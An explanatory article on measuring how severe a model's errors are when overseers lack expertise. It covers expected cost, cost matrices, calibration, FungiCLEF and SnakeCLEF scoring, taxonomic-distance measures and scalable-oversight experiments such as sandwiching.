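# Measuring how bad a model's errors are when overseers cannot judge severity

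## Why is counting errors not enough?

The severity of an error is how bad its consequences are if someone acts on it. An error here is any output that departs from the right one, such as a wrong diagnosis, a false date or the omission of a needed warning. People who evaluate AI models mostly report how often errors occur, either as an error rate (wrong outputs divided by cases tested) or as accuracy (one minus the error rate). Neither measures severity, because every error adds one to the count whatever its consequences. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares a slip in a practice algebra problem, which does the student little harm, with a wrong medication dose, which can cause an overdose or delay urgent treatment.

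The gap between the number of errors and their severity matters most to overseers, the people or organizations that evaluate a model and then rely on the result, such as a hospital buying a drug-advice system or a regulator licensing it. An overseer with an answer key can count mistakes without understanding them, but judging their severity takes knowledge of the subject. Overseers often turn to a model because they lack that knowledge.

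### Cost and expected cost

A cost is a number for the severity of one kind of error. It need not be money. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives wasted time and the severity of an illness as examples, and Turney, in *Types of Cost in Inductive Concept Learning*, allows any unit from dollars to abstract units of utility. Given a cost for every kind of error, the expected cost of using a model on one case is a sum:

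expected cost = r₁c₁ + r₂c₂ + … + rₙcₙ

Here r is the share of cases on which the model makes an error of a given kind, and c is the cost of that kind. If every c is 1 and no case contains more than one error, the sum is the error rate. An error rate is therefore an expected cost that treats all errors as equally costly, and anyone who ranks models by it has accepted that assumption, usually without examining it. Turney's earlier *Cost-Sensitive Classification* (1995) states that minimizing cost and maximizing accuracy are the same task when all errors have equal costs. Turney thought equal costs were unlikely to suit most of medicine, and also found that figures for the real costs were hard to find.

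Errors of the same kind can also differ in severity. Turney points out that a missed fraud costs more when more money is at stake, and that the same misdiagnosis may be worse in an elderly patient. Lei and colleagues give each of their 15,000 test questions its own cost.

Suppose two models, A and B, each handle 1,000 cases, and their errors are either mild or severe.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
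| Mild errors | 49 | 25 |
| Severe errors | 1 | 5 |
| All errors | 50 | 30 |
| Total cost, mild = 1 and severe = 100 | 149 | 525 |

By error rate B is the better model, 3% against 5%. By cost it is three and a half times worse.

Expected cost also equals the error rate multiplied by the average cost of an error: 0.05 × 2.98 for A and 0.03 × 17.5 for B. Counting errors is therefore enough to rank the two models correctly if their average errors cost about the same. Checking whether they do requires people who can grade the errors. For *Performance stability despite iteration*, a test of ChatGPT and DeepSeek on Chinese medical licensing exams, two senior clinicians rated each wrong answer as high-risk or low-risk.

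The share of errors that are dangerous can differ a good deal between models. In *Large language models management of complex medication regimens*, clinicians reviewed drug recommendations from four models that are now several generations old. Llama-2-70b made more medication errors than Claude-2 (a median of 48 against 34), but the clinicians reported potentially life-threatening advice half as often for Llama-2-70b (28.6% against 57.1%). This is the same reversal as between A and B, though it is based on only seven patient cases.

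A model can still be the better choice when a larger share of its errors are harmful. *Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance* (2026) counted 17 errors by OpenAI's o3, 11 of them harmful, and 114 by Mistral Large, 37 of them harmful. An o3 error was about twice as likely to be harmful, but o3 made so few errors that it still made fewer harmful ones in total.

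*Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) tested five models on 100 orthodontic questions and found unsupported content in 449 of the 500 answers (89.8%), most often a citation that could not be verified. Only 65 answers (13.0%) contained something that could change a patient's treatment. The rate of unsupported content ranged from 73% to 100% across models, while the rate of errors that could affect treatment ranged from 10% to 16%, so much of the difference in the first rate came from how the models handled references. Allaf and Ozcan defined the severity tiers themselves, and 45 of their questions contained a planted falsehood, so these percentages are stress-test results and a poor guide to error rates in ordinary use.

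Some evaluators report expected harm directly. *Structural error asymmetry and harm-weighted analysis of ChatGPT versus ICU Physicians* (2026) compared ChatGPT with physicians at diagnosing disturbances of the body's acid–base balance, and weighted false reassurance most heavily. The mean harm score per case was 0.064 for the physicians and 0.184 for ChatGPT. The median was zero for both, so the whole difference came from a minority of cases.

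### Omission and commission

An error of commission is a wrong answer or action, and an error of omission is the failure to give a needed one. The two can differ in severity even on the same question, and Lei and colleagues score them separately. A model gains 1 point for a correct answer or a justified refusal and loses 2 for refusing a question it had enough information to answer. For a wrong answer, it loses an amount specific to the question, which they estimate with language-model judges. Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiMo V2.5 both answer about 60.5% of the answerable questions correctly, but they score 0.82 and 0.75 on an overall utility scale from 0 to 1. Severity explains only part of that gap, because Gemini also declined more of the questions that no model should have answered (90% against 82%).

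Evaluations that look only for false statements can miss most of what goes wrong. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation of Initial Senior Physician Ward Round Records* (2026) compared GPT-5.1 and physicians on records for poisoning patients. Their fabrication rates were similar, at 0.24 per record for GPT-5.1 and 0.28 for physicians, but GPT-5.1 averaged 1.45 omissions per record and physicians 0.68.

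An omission is also harder to spot, because there is nothing on the page to check. Even specialists can miss omissions. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, studied two hospital teams that tried to list everything that could go wrong in the use of two antibiotics. Neither team listed omitted doses, which were the most common failure in the hospitals' own incident reports (seven of the 22 relevant incidents).

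### Noticing, ranking and measuring

An overseer's judgment can be limited in three different ways. The overseer may miss an error, may notice two errors but be unable to say which is worse, or may know which is worse but not whether it is twice as bad or a thousand times as bad. Models A and B show the effect of each limitation.

Say the severe errors are exactly those that only a specialist would recognize. An overseer who misses them sees 49 errors from A and 25 from B, and prefers B by an even wider margin than the full count would give. An overseer who notices everything but cannot rank has 50 errors against 30, and still prefers B. One who can rank knows that A made one severe error and B five, and now has a real dilemma, since B is better on mild errors and worse on severe ones. If a severe error is twice as bad as a mild one, A costs 51 and B 35. If it is a hundred times as bad, the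 order flips. (Somewhere between lies a break-even weight, at which the two models cost the same.)

Often the limit is time. Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, argues that people could judge most of an AI system's actions if they investigated each one for long enough, but they do not have time to do so for every action when there are very many. Such an overseer has all three handicaps on a normal working day, but might have none if given a month for a single case.

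### Why ranks do not add up

Grades such as mild, moderate and severe form an ordinal scale, which gives only their order. Money and weight are on ratio scales, which have a true zero, so "three times as much" is meaningful. Numbering the grades 1, 2 and 3 does not turn an ordinal scale into a ratio scale. Shebl and colleagues note that a score of 4 on an ordinal scale is better than a 2 but not twice as good, and that the step from 2 to 4 need not equal the step from 1 to 3. Sums and averages depend on the sizes of these steps. Weighting a severe error at 2 or at 100 is consistent with the ranking, but the two weights lead to opposite conclusions about A and B.

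Hospitals run into this problem with failure mode and effects analysis, a method adopted from the aerospace and car industries. A team scores each possible failure, usually from 1 to 10, on severity, probability and detectability (how likely someone is to discover the failure), then multiplies the three scores. A failure with severity 3, probability 8 and detectability 8 gets 192. So does one with severity 8, probability 3 and detectability 8, although a frequent nuisance and a rare disaster call for different responses. Adding one point of severity to each raises the totals to 256 and 216, so the nuisance then ranks higher. Shebl and colleagues judged the multiplication invalid. Hospital teams still use it, as *Failure mode and effects analysis-guided digital redesign of the intraoperative frozen-section specimen pathway* (2026) shows.

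Severity, frequency and ease of detection are worth keeping separate even when nobody multiplies them together. A tenfold overdose is equally severe whether it happens weekly or once a decade, and whether or not a pharmacist usually catches it. Expected cost is severity multiplied by frequency, which is legitimate because frequency is a measured proportion and cost is supposed to be on a ratio scale. Ease of detection belongs with frequency, because catching an error in time prevents anyone from acting on it.

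*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) shows that comparisons of error severity can depend heavily on how the grades are spaced. Wang scored the answers of 21 language models from 0 to 4 in half-point steps. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B had the same error rate, 0.586, but the number of errors fell more slowly for DeepSeek as severity rose. Wang writes that a wrong date and a fabricated court ruling differ by orders of magnitude, yet the worst fabrication scores 4 and the smallest slip 0.5, a factor of only eight. The grades therefore can't be used unchanged to weight errors by how bad they are. Wang summarizes each model by a slope, borrowed from the study of earthquakes, which depends on the average grade above a cutoff. When Wang merged the nine grades into five, the new ranking of the models had a correlation of only 0.16 with the old one. The rubric also grades how false a statement is, which is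 related to severity but not the same.

### Studying overseers who know less than the model

Researchers call the wider problem scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task requires. It is hard to study directly, because researchers can't tell whether the supervision worked without someone who knows better than the model.

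Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed a now-standard way around this problem, known as sandwiching. Researchers pick a task at which the model is better than one group of people but worse than another group, the experts. The less capable group has to get good work out of the model without the experts' help. For example, people who cannot code supervise a coding model, or people who speak only French supervise a model that translates into English. The experts then judge how well the less capable group did.

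Bowman and colleagues ran the first experiment of this kind, in a simplified form that used answer keys in place of experts. Participants answered difficult multiple-choice questions with and without a chat assistant that was itself often wrong. With the assistant, their accuracy rose from 57% to 75% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, and from 49% to 77% on questions about a long story that they had only five minutes to consult. The assistant alone scored at best 66% and 67%. Each task had only four participants, after the researchers dropped one from each group for doing too well unaided. Participants sometimes accepted confident falsehoods that they could not check. When their pooled vote on MMLU reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

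In the full design, the experts judge both how often oversight fails and "how harmful its failures are likely to be". The experiment measured only how often it failed. It counted every wrong answer to an exam question equally, and nobody was going to act on those answers.

Sandwiching remains in use. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), non-experts guide a model that writes software requirements. Sandwiching needs experts for comparison, but *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) addresses tasks beyond any single expert's competence. The methods have also largely been confined to research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI developer using such protocols in production.

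The same design works for severity. Experts and non-experts grade the same model errors, and the researcher measures how far the two sets of grades agree. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that two raters reach. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa is unreliable when the thing being graded is rare. Allaf and Ozcan obtained a perfect kappa of 1.00 for three types of error that each appeared only three to six times in 50 answers, and they do not treat it as evidence of reliability. Severe errors are often rare. Model A made one in 1,000 cases, so two raters' agreement about its severe errors would depend on that single answer.

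## How does a cost matrix score errors?

A cost matrix is a table that gives a cost for every pair of true answer and model answer. The expected-cost sum needs a list of the kinds of error, and the matrix supplies one, because each cell is a kind. A small example comes from FungiCLEF 2024, a contest in identifying fungi from photographs. Picek, Šulc and Matas, in *Overview of FungiCLEF 2024*, give these costs for confusing edible and poisonous species:

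| | Actually edible | Actually poisonous |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer: edible | 0 | 100 |
| Model's answer: poisonous | 1 | 0 |

An overseer with an answer key can score a model by looking up the cost for each test case in the table and averaging the costs. The table can also show which answer the model should give. This requires knowing how probable each possible answer is, but not which one is true.

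### Choosing the cheapest answer

Models that sort things into classes usually produce a probability for each class, and the obvious policy is to answer with the most probable one. Elkan instead picks the class with the lowest expected cost, a rule also known as conditional risk minimization. The expected cost of answering i in case x is

L(x, i) = Σⱼ P(j | x) · C(i, j)

where P(j | x) is the probability that the true class is j and C(i, j) is the cost of answering i when the truth is j. For a mushroom that is poisonous with probability p, the two sums are short:

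expected cost of "edible" = 100p

expected cost of "poisonous" = 1 − p

"Edible" has the lower expected cost only when 100p < 1 − p, which means the probability p that the mushroom is poisonous is below 1/101, or just under 1%. A mushroom with a 5% chance of being poisonous should therefore be labeled "poisonous", even though that label is probably wrong, because its expected cost is 0.95, compared with 5 for "edible". If both errors had equal costs, the threshold would be 50%, and the most probable label would always have the lowest expected cost.

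When correct answers have zero cost, the decision threshold in any two-class problem is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the costs of a false alarm and a miss. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so an overseer filling in the matrix only has to judge how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. A wrong ratio shifts the threshold for every case.

The threshold varies from case to case when the costs do, as with fraud. In Elkan's example, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. It loses the whole amount if it approves a fraudulent payment, and earns 2% of the amount if it approves a legitimate one. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment if the chance of fraud is above 40%, and a $1,000 payment if the chance is above about 4%.

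The costs are applied only after the model has produced its probabilities, so the people who build the model do not need to know them. A hospital and a research station can use different matrices with the same model, and either can revise its matrix without retraining the model. Perello Nieto's *Introduction to Optimal Decision Making* lists the ability to change costs during deployment as one of the approach's features.

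### Changes that leave every decision the same

Elkan shows that multiplying every cost in a matrix by the same positive number doesn't change any decision, because it only changes the unit, as from dollars to cents. Adding the same number to every cost doesn't either, because it only moves the zero point. Costs of 100 and 1 therefore lead to the same decisions as costs of 1 and 0.01, and an average cost of 0.07 in one contest can't be compared with 0.24 in another that uses a different matrix.

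Adding a number to a single column also doesn't change which answer is best. Each column holds the costs for one true class, so the same amount is added whatever the model answers. This helps explain the flaw in a matrix that Elkan criticizes, published with a widely used set of German loan applications. The matrix assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to the other two outcomes. But refusing a loan neither gains nor loses the bank money, whoever the customer is, so the two refusal cells should be equal. The 1 represents lost profit, yet the matrix includes no matching gain for a loan that the customer repays.

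Elkan tests the matrix on two groups of four customers. In the first group, all four receive loans and repay them, so the bank gains 4. The second group has one customer for each cell of the matrix, and the bank loses 4. The bank's results differ by 8, but the matrix gives total costs of 0 and 6, a difference of only 6. Subtracting 1 from both entries in the column for customers who would repay makes the two refusal cells equal and restores the difference of 8. Because this correction changes both entries by the same amount, the faulty matrix still leads to the right decision on every loan, and it ranks two models correctly if both faced the same customers. Its totals are misleading when compared across different groups of customers, as an overseer might do when two vendors each report results on their own data.

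An overseer can check for faults of this sort without knowing anything about the subject. Elkan adds two conditions. First, a wrong answer should cost more than the right one for the same case. If a two-class matrix breaks this condition for one of its classes, the best policy is to give the same answer every time. Second, no answer should cost at least as much as another whatever the truth is, because there would then never be a reason to give it.

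### Why the probabilities must be calibrated

A threshold of 1 in 101 is reliable only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things happen. Of all the mushrooms to which a calibrated model gives a 1% chance of being poisonous, about one in a hundred is. Suppose a model gives 0.5% to a group of mushrooms of which 3% are poisonous. The rule labels them all edible, at an average cost of 3 each, whereas labeling them all poisonous would have cost an average of 0.97 each. The error rate would not reveal the problem, because "edible" is the right answer for 97% of the group.

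*Class Probability Estimation and Cost-Sensitive Classification Decisions* reports that computed probabilities have often proven inaccurate. Elkan discusses naive Bayes classifiers, which usually rank cases correctly but give probabilities that cluster towards 0 and 1. For such models, Elkan recommends ignoring the theoretical threshold and choosing one by testing on real data.

A model that is well calibrated in one place can be poorly calibrated in another. Elkan derives a formula for correcting a probability when a class becomes more or less common. In *Say No to the Poisonous Fungi*, Tan, Li and colleagues count 12,977 poisonous specimens among the contest's 295,938 training images, or 4.4%. If a forager collects in a wood where 20% of the mushrooms are poisonous, Elkan's formula raises a predicted 1% chance of poison to about 5%, far above the threshold. The correction assumes that the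 poisonous and edible mushrooms in that wood each look like those in the training images.

Some developers build the costs into the training data instead. By Elkan's formula, moving a model's threshold from 50% to 1 in 101 this way requires keeping only one edible example in every hundred. Elkan argues that such rebalancing has little effect on the standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods of the time, and advises training on the original data and applying the costs afterwards.

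### FungiCLEF 2024: three tracks and three winners

Entrants in FungiCLEF 2024 had to choose among 1,604 species or answer "unknown" for a species missing from the training data. A full cost matrix for these species has more than 2.5 million cells for wrong answers. The organizers sorted the species into edible and poisonous, which let them fill those cells with only two numbers. Another way to fill them would be to derive costs from the tree of species.

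They scored each program on three tracks. Track 1 is the plain error rate. Track 2 is the average cost under the matrix above, so a program that names the wrong species pays nothing if it gets the edibility right. Track 3 adds the two together and decided the official ranking. Seven teams took part, and a different team won each track. Lower scores are better:

| Team | Track 1: plain error | Track 2: poison cost | Track 3: sum |
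|---|---|---|---|
| IES | 0.276 | 0.081 | **0.362** |
| jack-etheredge | **0.240** | 0.082 | 0.407 |
| upupup | 0.377 | **0.072** | 0.513 |
| chirmy | 0.269 | 0.396 | 0.667 |
| Organizers' baseline | 0.500 | 0.651 | 1.153 |

The rows do not add up because a team's scores on different tracks could come from different submissions. *Poison-Aware Open-Set Fungi Classification*, by Wolf, Thelen and Beyerer, who competed as IES, gives the team's Track 3 score as 0.401, the sum of 0.311 and 0.090. IES still wins with that score, but by 0.006 instead of 0.045.

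An overseer who looked only at plain error would rate chirmy slightly above IES, although chirmy's poison cost was almost five times as high. The team DS@GT, which had trouble submitting its program, beat the baseline on plain error with 0.391 but had a poison cost of 1.604. A program that labelled every mushroom poisonous would have a poison cost of at most 1, because each false alarm costs 1 and it would miss no poisonous mushrooms. An overseer who knew nothing about fungi could have rejected DS@GT's entry from that comparison alone.

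Wolf and colleagues won by changing how their program turned probabilities into answers. The program ranks all species by confidence, then moves the highest-ranked poisonous species to the top if its confidence is more than the leader's divided by a fixed factor, which they set at 13 for the final entry. For example, if the leader is an edible species with a confidence of 0.65, the poisonous species replaces it at any confidence above 0.05. In their own tests, a factor of 10 cut the poison cost from 0.181 to 0.076 and raised plain error only from 0.410 to 0.416.

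The matrix seems to justify a much larger factor. With only two candidate species, a threshold of 1 in 101 corresponds to a factor of 100. Every false alarm also incurs Track 3's penalty of 1 for a wrong species, which lowers the ideal factor to about 50. Yet when Wolf and colleagues raised the factor from 10 to 20, the poison cost rose slightly, to 0.079. This means that fewer than 1 in 101 of the newly relabelled mushrooms were poisonous, whereas a calibrated model choosing between two species would have given them a 5% to 9% chance of being poisonous. The program was probably overconfident about poisonous species, though a handful of mushrooms could account for so small a change. Wolf and colleagues picked 13 because it did best on the public test data. Elkan recommends this kind of trial and error for uncalibrated models.

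Wolf and colleagues also lowered the poison cost by changing the training. When they added the task of recognizing a fungus's genus (its group of related species), the poison cost fell from 0.220 to 0.181, while plain error barely changed (0.413 to 0.410). Their explanation is that most genera contain only edible species.

Tan and colleagues, who competed as upupup and won Track 2, came closer to the textbook rule. They merged all the poisonous species into a single class and labelled a mushroom poisonous whenever the probability of that class exceeded 0.01, close to the rule's threshold of 1 in 101. Lowering their threshold from 0.2 to 0.01 cut their poison cost in tests from 0.258 to 0.123. A separate model then identified the poisonous species. They trained with costs of 5 for a wrong species of the right edibility, 10 for a false alarm and 100 for a miss. They did not use the official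 costs because those are zero for any wrong species of the right edibility, so training on them would not push a model towards the correct species.

Cost-weighted scoring does not always change the winner. Picek, Šulc and colleagues used the same costs of 100 and 1 a year earlier in *Overview of FungiCLEF 2023*, and one team came first on every track. Only second and third place changed, with the team that had the second-lowest error rate falling to third on poison cost.

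### SnakeCLEF 2023 and its imaginary antivenom

SnakeCLEF is a sister contest in which programs name a snake from photographs and the place where someone saw it. For the 2023 edition, Picek, Chamidullin and colleagues, in *Overview of SnakeCLEF 2023*, set a cost of 0 for the right species and these costs for a wrong one:

| | Actually harmless | Actually venomous |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer: a harmless species | 1 | 5 |
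| Model's answer: a venomous species | 2 | 2 |

Suppose a program has narrowed a snake down to two lookalikes, the harmless Laotian wolfsnake and the venomous banded krait. If p is the probability that it is a krait, the expected cost is 5p for answering "wolfsnake" and 2(1 − p) for answering "krait". "Wolfsnake" has the lower expected cost until p reaches 2/7, about 29%. A program that minimizes expected cost would thus call a snake harmless when there is a 25% chance that it is a krait, while a FungiCLEF program should not call a mushroom edible when there is a 1% chance that it is poisonous.

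The costs still changed who won. The winning team, word2vector, had a total cost of 908 over 3,765 observations, and the runner-up, BBracke, had 1,409. BBracke was better at naming species, with a macro F1 score (an accuracy measure that gives rare and common species equal weight) of 61.4% against 53.6%. When word2vector's program had low confidence in its prediction, it answered with a venomous species if any of its five most probable candidates was venomous. Picek and colleagues suspect that this rule explains the team's lower cost. All of the advantage came from India, where word2vector's cost was 648 and BBracke's was 1,170. In Central America, BBracke's cost was slightly lower, at 239 against 260.

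To simplify the scoring, the organizers assumed that a single antivenom works against every venomous bite and does no serious harm to a healthy person, while acknowledging that both assumptions are false. They said they were not claiming that the costs reflected the risks in practice, and that realistic costs would depend on "what exactly follows after the recognition process."

The costs do not follow from the assumptions. If one antivenom treated every bite, mistaking one venomous snake for another would make no difference to the patient, yet the matrix gives that error a cost of 2, twice the cost of confusing two harmless snakes. ImageCLEF's *SnakeCLEF 2023*, the contest's page for entrants, states that calling a harmless snake venomous will carry no penalty, but then lists a cost of 2 for it.

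A cost of 2 for confusing two venomous snakes may be far too low, because the mistake can lead a doctor to choose the wrong antivenom, and no universal antivenom exists yet. Laustsen (2026), in *Engineering Antivenom*, explains that venom differs between species and even between populations of one species in different regions, so treatments often have to match the local snakes. The products on the World Health Organization (WHO) *List of Product Assessment Outcomes* are for particular species in specific regions. The nearest thing to a universal product is an experimental 2025 mixture of two human antibodies and a drug, described in *Five Hot Topics in Tropical Medicine*. It protected fully against the venom of 13 of the 19 species tested and partially against the other six, but all 19 were elapids, the family of cobras and kraits, so the tests left out vipers. In February 2026 WHO (2026)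 published its first specifications for new kinds of snakebite treatment, as guidance for products still in development.

Antivenom can also cause harm, but estimates of how often vary widely. *Livestock herding and Fulani ethnicity are a combined risk factor for development of early adverse reactions to antivenom treatment* puts adverse reactions at around 20% of patients on average and up to 88% for some brands. *Early Adverse Reactions to Snake Antivenom* (Sriapha, Rittilert and colleagues, 2022) found early reactions in 22.5% of 684 patients in Thailand, while *Adverse Reactions after Administration of Antivenom in Korea* reports reactions of any kind in only 4.1%. Most reactions are mild, and Laustsen describes severe allergic reactions as relatively uncommon with well-made modern products. However, *Randomised Controlled Double-Blind Non-Inferiority Trial of Two Antivenoms for Saw-Scaled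 or Carpet Viper (Echis ocellatus) Envenoming in Nigeria* reports severe reactions in 10.8% of patients given one antivenom and 5.3% of those given the other. These patients needed treatment for venomous bites, so the figures are only a rough guide to the risk of giving antivenom to someone with a harmless bite.

A wasted dose of antivenom can also harm the next patient where supplies are short. The Guardian Nigeria's *Antivenom shortages hit hospitals amid snakebite surge* reports a survey of 904 health workers in Nigeria, Brazil, India and Indonesia, in which half of the facilities lacked full capacity to treat snakebite.

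The medical evidence supports the order of the costs but doesn't establish the specific values of 5 and 2. According to WHO, antivenom is the only treatment that can prevent or reverse the effects of venom, so missing a venomous bite can be fatal. Picek and colleagues note that needless antivenom can also kill, but that patients more often come to harm when they need antivenom and don't get it.

### What people do after the answer

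Elkan's definition of a prediction is that choosing a class means acting as if it were the true one. The definition gives each answer exactly one action, and it lets the matrix leave actions out altogether. In practice, people who get the same answer do different things. A cost is really an average over those actions:

C(i, j) = Σₐ P(a | i) · H(a, j)

Here P(a | i) is the share of users who take action a after answer i, and H(a, j) is the harm a causes when the truth is j. A published matrix contains only the left side of the equation. A reader who sees a cost of 100 cannot tell whether it stands for a moderate illness that is sure to happen or a small chance of death, or how many people the author expected to eat the mushroom.

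Suppose foragers start showing every mushroom labelled edible to an expert, who catches nine out of ten poisonous ones. The cost of a miss falls from 100 to 10, and the threshold for labelling a mushroom "poisonous" rises from a 1 in 101 chance of poison to 1 in 11. If the same model gives the same mushroom a 5% chance of being poisonous, the label should now be "edible" instead of "poisonous".

In FungiCLEF, answering "unknown" for a known poisonous mushroom can cost 100 or 0.1, depending on the user for whom the cost matrix was designed. Wolf and colleagues point out that Track 2 counts "unknown" as edible, so the answer costs 100. They made their program much less likely to answer "unknown" when its leading candidate was poisonous. A cautious forager, though, would probably leave an unidentified mushroom alone. The 2023 contest had an additional matrix for scientists collecting biological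 records, who want to know about possible new species and can check a doubtful specimen. In that matrix, labelling a known species "unknown" costs 0.1, confusing two known species costs 1, and missing a species absent from the training data costs 10.

For snakebite, what staff do with a prediction depends heavily on the clinic. An adverse reaction to antivenom forces staff to pause treatment and may require extra medicines and resuscitation equipment, which the rural facilities closest to most victims often lack, as *Livestock herding and Fulani ethnicity* notes. Calling a harmless snake venomous is therefore more dangerous there than in a city hospital, and so is calling a venomous snake harmless if the patient then has to travel for treatment. If staff choose treatment from symptoms and ignore the program, neither mistake matters much. *Overview of SnakeCLEF 2024* added snakes from southern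 Africa to those from India and Central America, and used the same costs of 1, 2, 2 and 5 for all three regions to keep results comparable with the previous year's.

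## Can distance in a taxonomy stand in for severity?

No one will fill in a full cost matrix for FungiCLEF's species cell by cell, but biologists have already sorted those species into genera, families and orders. If confusing two species is a more serious mistake the more distantly they are related, an overseer who knows nothing about fungi can use this taxonomy to fill in every cell.

Some researchers in image recognition treat distance in a taxonomy as a measure of how severe an error is. Wu, Tygert and LeCun (2017), in *Hierarchical loss for classification*, argue that failing to tell a sheepdog from a skyscraper should be penalized more than failing to tell it from a poodle, because sheepdogs and poodles are both dogs. Taxonomies already exist for everyday objects. WordNet, a database of English words, arranges nouns into a hierarchy of kinds, and ImageNet, a large collection of labeled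 photographs, takes its classes from WordNet. *LCA-on-the-Line* (2024) gives "mistake severity" and "taxonomic distance" as two names for the same measurement.

### Measuring distance on a tree

The lowest common ancestor of two classes is the smallest category that contains both. Its height is the number of steps from it down to the furthest class below it, so an individual class has height zero. Here is a small tree:

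- thing
  - animal
    - dog: sheepdog, poodle
    - cat: house cat, jaguar
  - structure
    - building: skyscraper, cottage

The lowest category that contains both a sheepdog and a poodle is "dog", which has height 1. For a sheepdog and a jaguar it is "animal", at height 2, and for a sheepdog and a skyscraper it is "thing", at height 3. The matrix uses these heights as the penalties for wrong answers, and a right answer gets zero.

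Researchers average the heights in three ways. Suppose a model sees four photographs of sheepdogs and answers "sheepdog" twice, "poodle" once and "skyscraper" once. The distances are 0, 0, 1 and 3. The mean over mistakes leaves out the two right answers, so it is 2. The mean over all cases is 1. The mean over the top k answers takes the k classes that the model ranks as most probable for a photograph and averages their distances from the truth. If k is 3 and those classes are sheepdog, poodle and jaguar, the mean is (0 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1.

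The mean height over all cases is an expected loss, with height as the loss, so it equals the error rate times the mean height over mistakes, here 0.5 × 2 = 1.

The top-k mean suits a model that hands a shortlist to a person or another program. In *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*, Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021) prefer that a self-driving car looking at a pole produce a shortlist of pole, lamppost and tree rather than pole, person and building. But the top-k mean ignores the order of the list. In *Hier-COS*, Sani and Anand (2025) built the best possible top-20 list for every picture in a standard set of 100 image classes, with the right answer first. Then they reversed every list, so that the first answer was always wrong. Both sets of lists had the same top-20 mean, 2.06. Sani and Anand propose a score that depends on the order.

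None of these averages works well for a model that answers in its own words. If the picture shows a sheepdog, "dog" is true but incomplete and "poodle" is false, yet both have a distance of 1. *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models* (Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues, 2025) separates them with hierarchical precision and recall. Precision is the share of the answer's path from the top of the tree that is also on the true path, and recall is the share of the true path that the answer's path covers. The true path here is thing, animal, dog, sheepdog. "Dog" gets a precision of 3/3 and a recall of 3/4, "poodle" gets 3/4 on both, and "skyscraper" gets 1/4 on both.

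### How ImageNet dropped the measure and others revived it

ImageNet's organizers ran a yearly recognition contest from 2010, and at first they scored entries by lowest-common-ancestor height as well as by two plain error rates. They reasoned, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), that confusing two breeds of dog does less harm than confusing a dog with a container ship. The hierarchical score ranked the entries in the same order as the plain error rates. From 2012 they used only the simplest measure, which counts an answer as right if the true class is among the model's five best guesses.

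*Making Better Mistakes* (Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) returned to the question by comparing well-known networks from several years of progress on ImageNet. The number of mistakes had fallen sharply, but their spread over the different heights had hardly changed. That would explain what the organizers saw. If every network's average mistake is about equally distant, the mean distance over all cases is roughly proportional to the error rate and ranks the networks in the same order.

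They then tried to train networks whose mistakes would land closer to the truth. They used one modest network, ResNet-18, and two datasets: 608 ImageNet classes under a WordNet tree of height 13, and iNaturalist 2019, with 1,010 species under an eight-level biological tree. Ordinary training rewards a network only for the probability it puts on the correct class. One of their alternatives, soft labels, also gives some credit for probability on related classes. The credit shrinks in proportion to exp(−βd), where d is the height of the common ancestor divided by the height of the tree, so a lower β is more generous to relatives. The other, hierarchical cross-entropy, breaks each prediction into a series of choices down the tree and gives less weight to the choices near the bottom. A higher α reduces that weight further. On the iNaturalist test images they report:

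| Training | Error rate | Mean over mistakes | Mean over all cases | Mean over top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.0% | 2.43 | 1.07 | 2.87 |
| Soft labels, β = 30 | 44.0% | 2.35 | 1.03 | 2.29 |
| Soft labels, β = 10 | 55.5% | 2.10 | 1.16 | 1.99 |
| Hierarchical cross-entropy, α = 0.1 | 44.0% | 2.33 | 1.03 | 2.70 |
| Hierarchical cross-entropy, α = 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.16 | 1.13 | 2.30 |

Bertinetto and colleagues present this as a trade-off, in which a developer can accept more mistakes in exchange for milder ones.

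Bertinetto and colleagues also scrambled the tree of species at random, retrained the networks, and measured distance on the scrambled tree. The networks' mistakes were much farther from the correct species than with the real tree, though in several settings the plain error rate was lower. Related species tend to look alike, so a network can easily learn to keep its mistakes within a real genus, but a random group of species gives it no visual pattern to learn. The researchers conclude that there may be limits to how far a developer can impose relationships chosen for a particular application. A tree that separates poisonous mushrooms from their edible lookalikes would probably run into those limits.

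Training on a tree worked even less well for Wu and colleagues. When they trained a text classifier directly on their own tree-based score, its accuracy on a collection of news stories fell from 80% to 21%, and its tree-based score fell from 0.85 to 0.51. They recommend the score mainly for measuring results.

### Extra mistakes can improve the average

Karthik and colleagues object that the mean over mistakes can improve when a model gets worse. Say one model makes m mistakes with a total distance of D, and a second model makes the same mistakes plus n more, with an additional distance of d. Then

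(D + d)/(m + n) ≤ D/m whenever d/n ≤ D/m

Adding mistakes that are milder than average lowers a model's average distance per mistake. A model with ten mistakes at a total distance of 30 averages 3. If it also starts calling ten sheepdogs poodles, each at a distance of 1, it averages 40/20, or 2. Its score has improved by a third, although it now makes twice as many mistakes. *Beyond One-Hot-Encoding* (2023) gives the extreme case. A model whose only mistake in the whole test is calling a maple a rocket scores worse than a model that gets every picture wrong but always picks something close, such as an oak for a maple.

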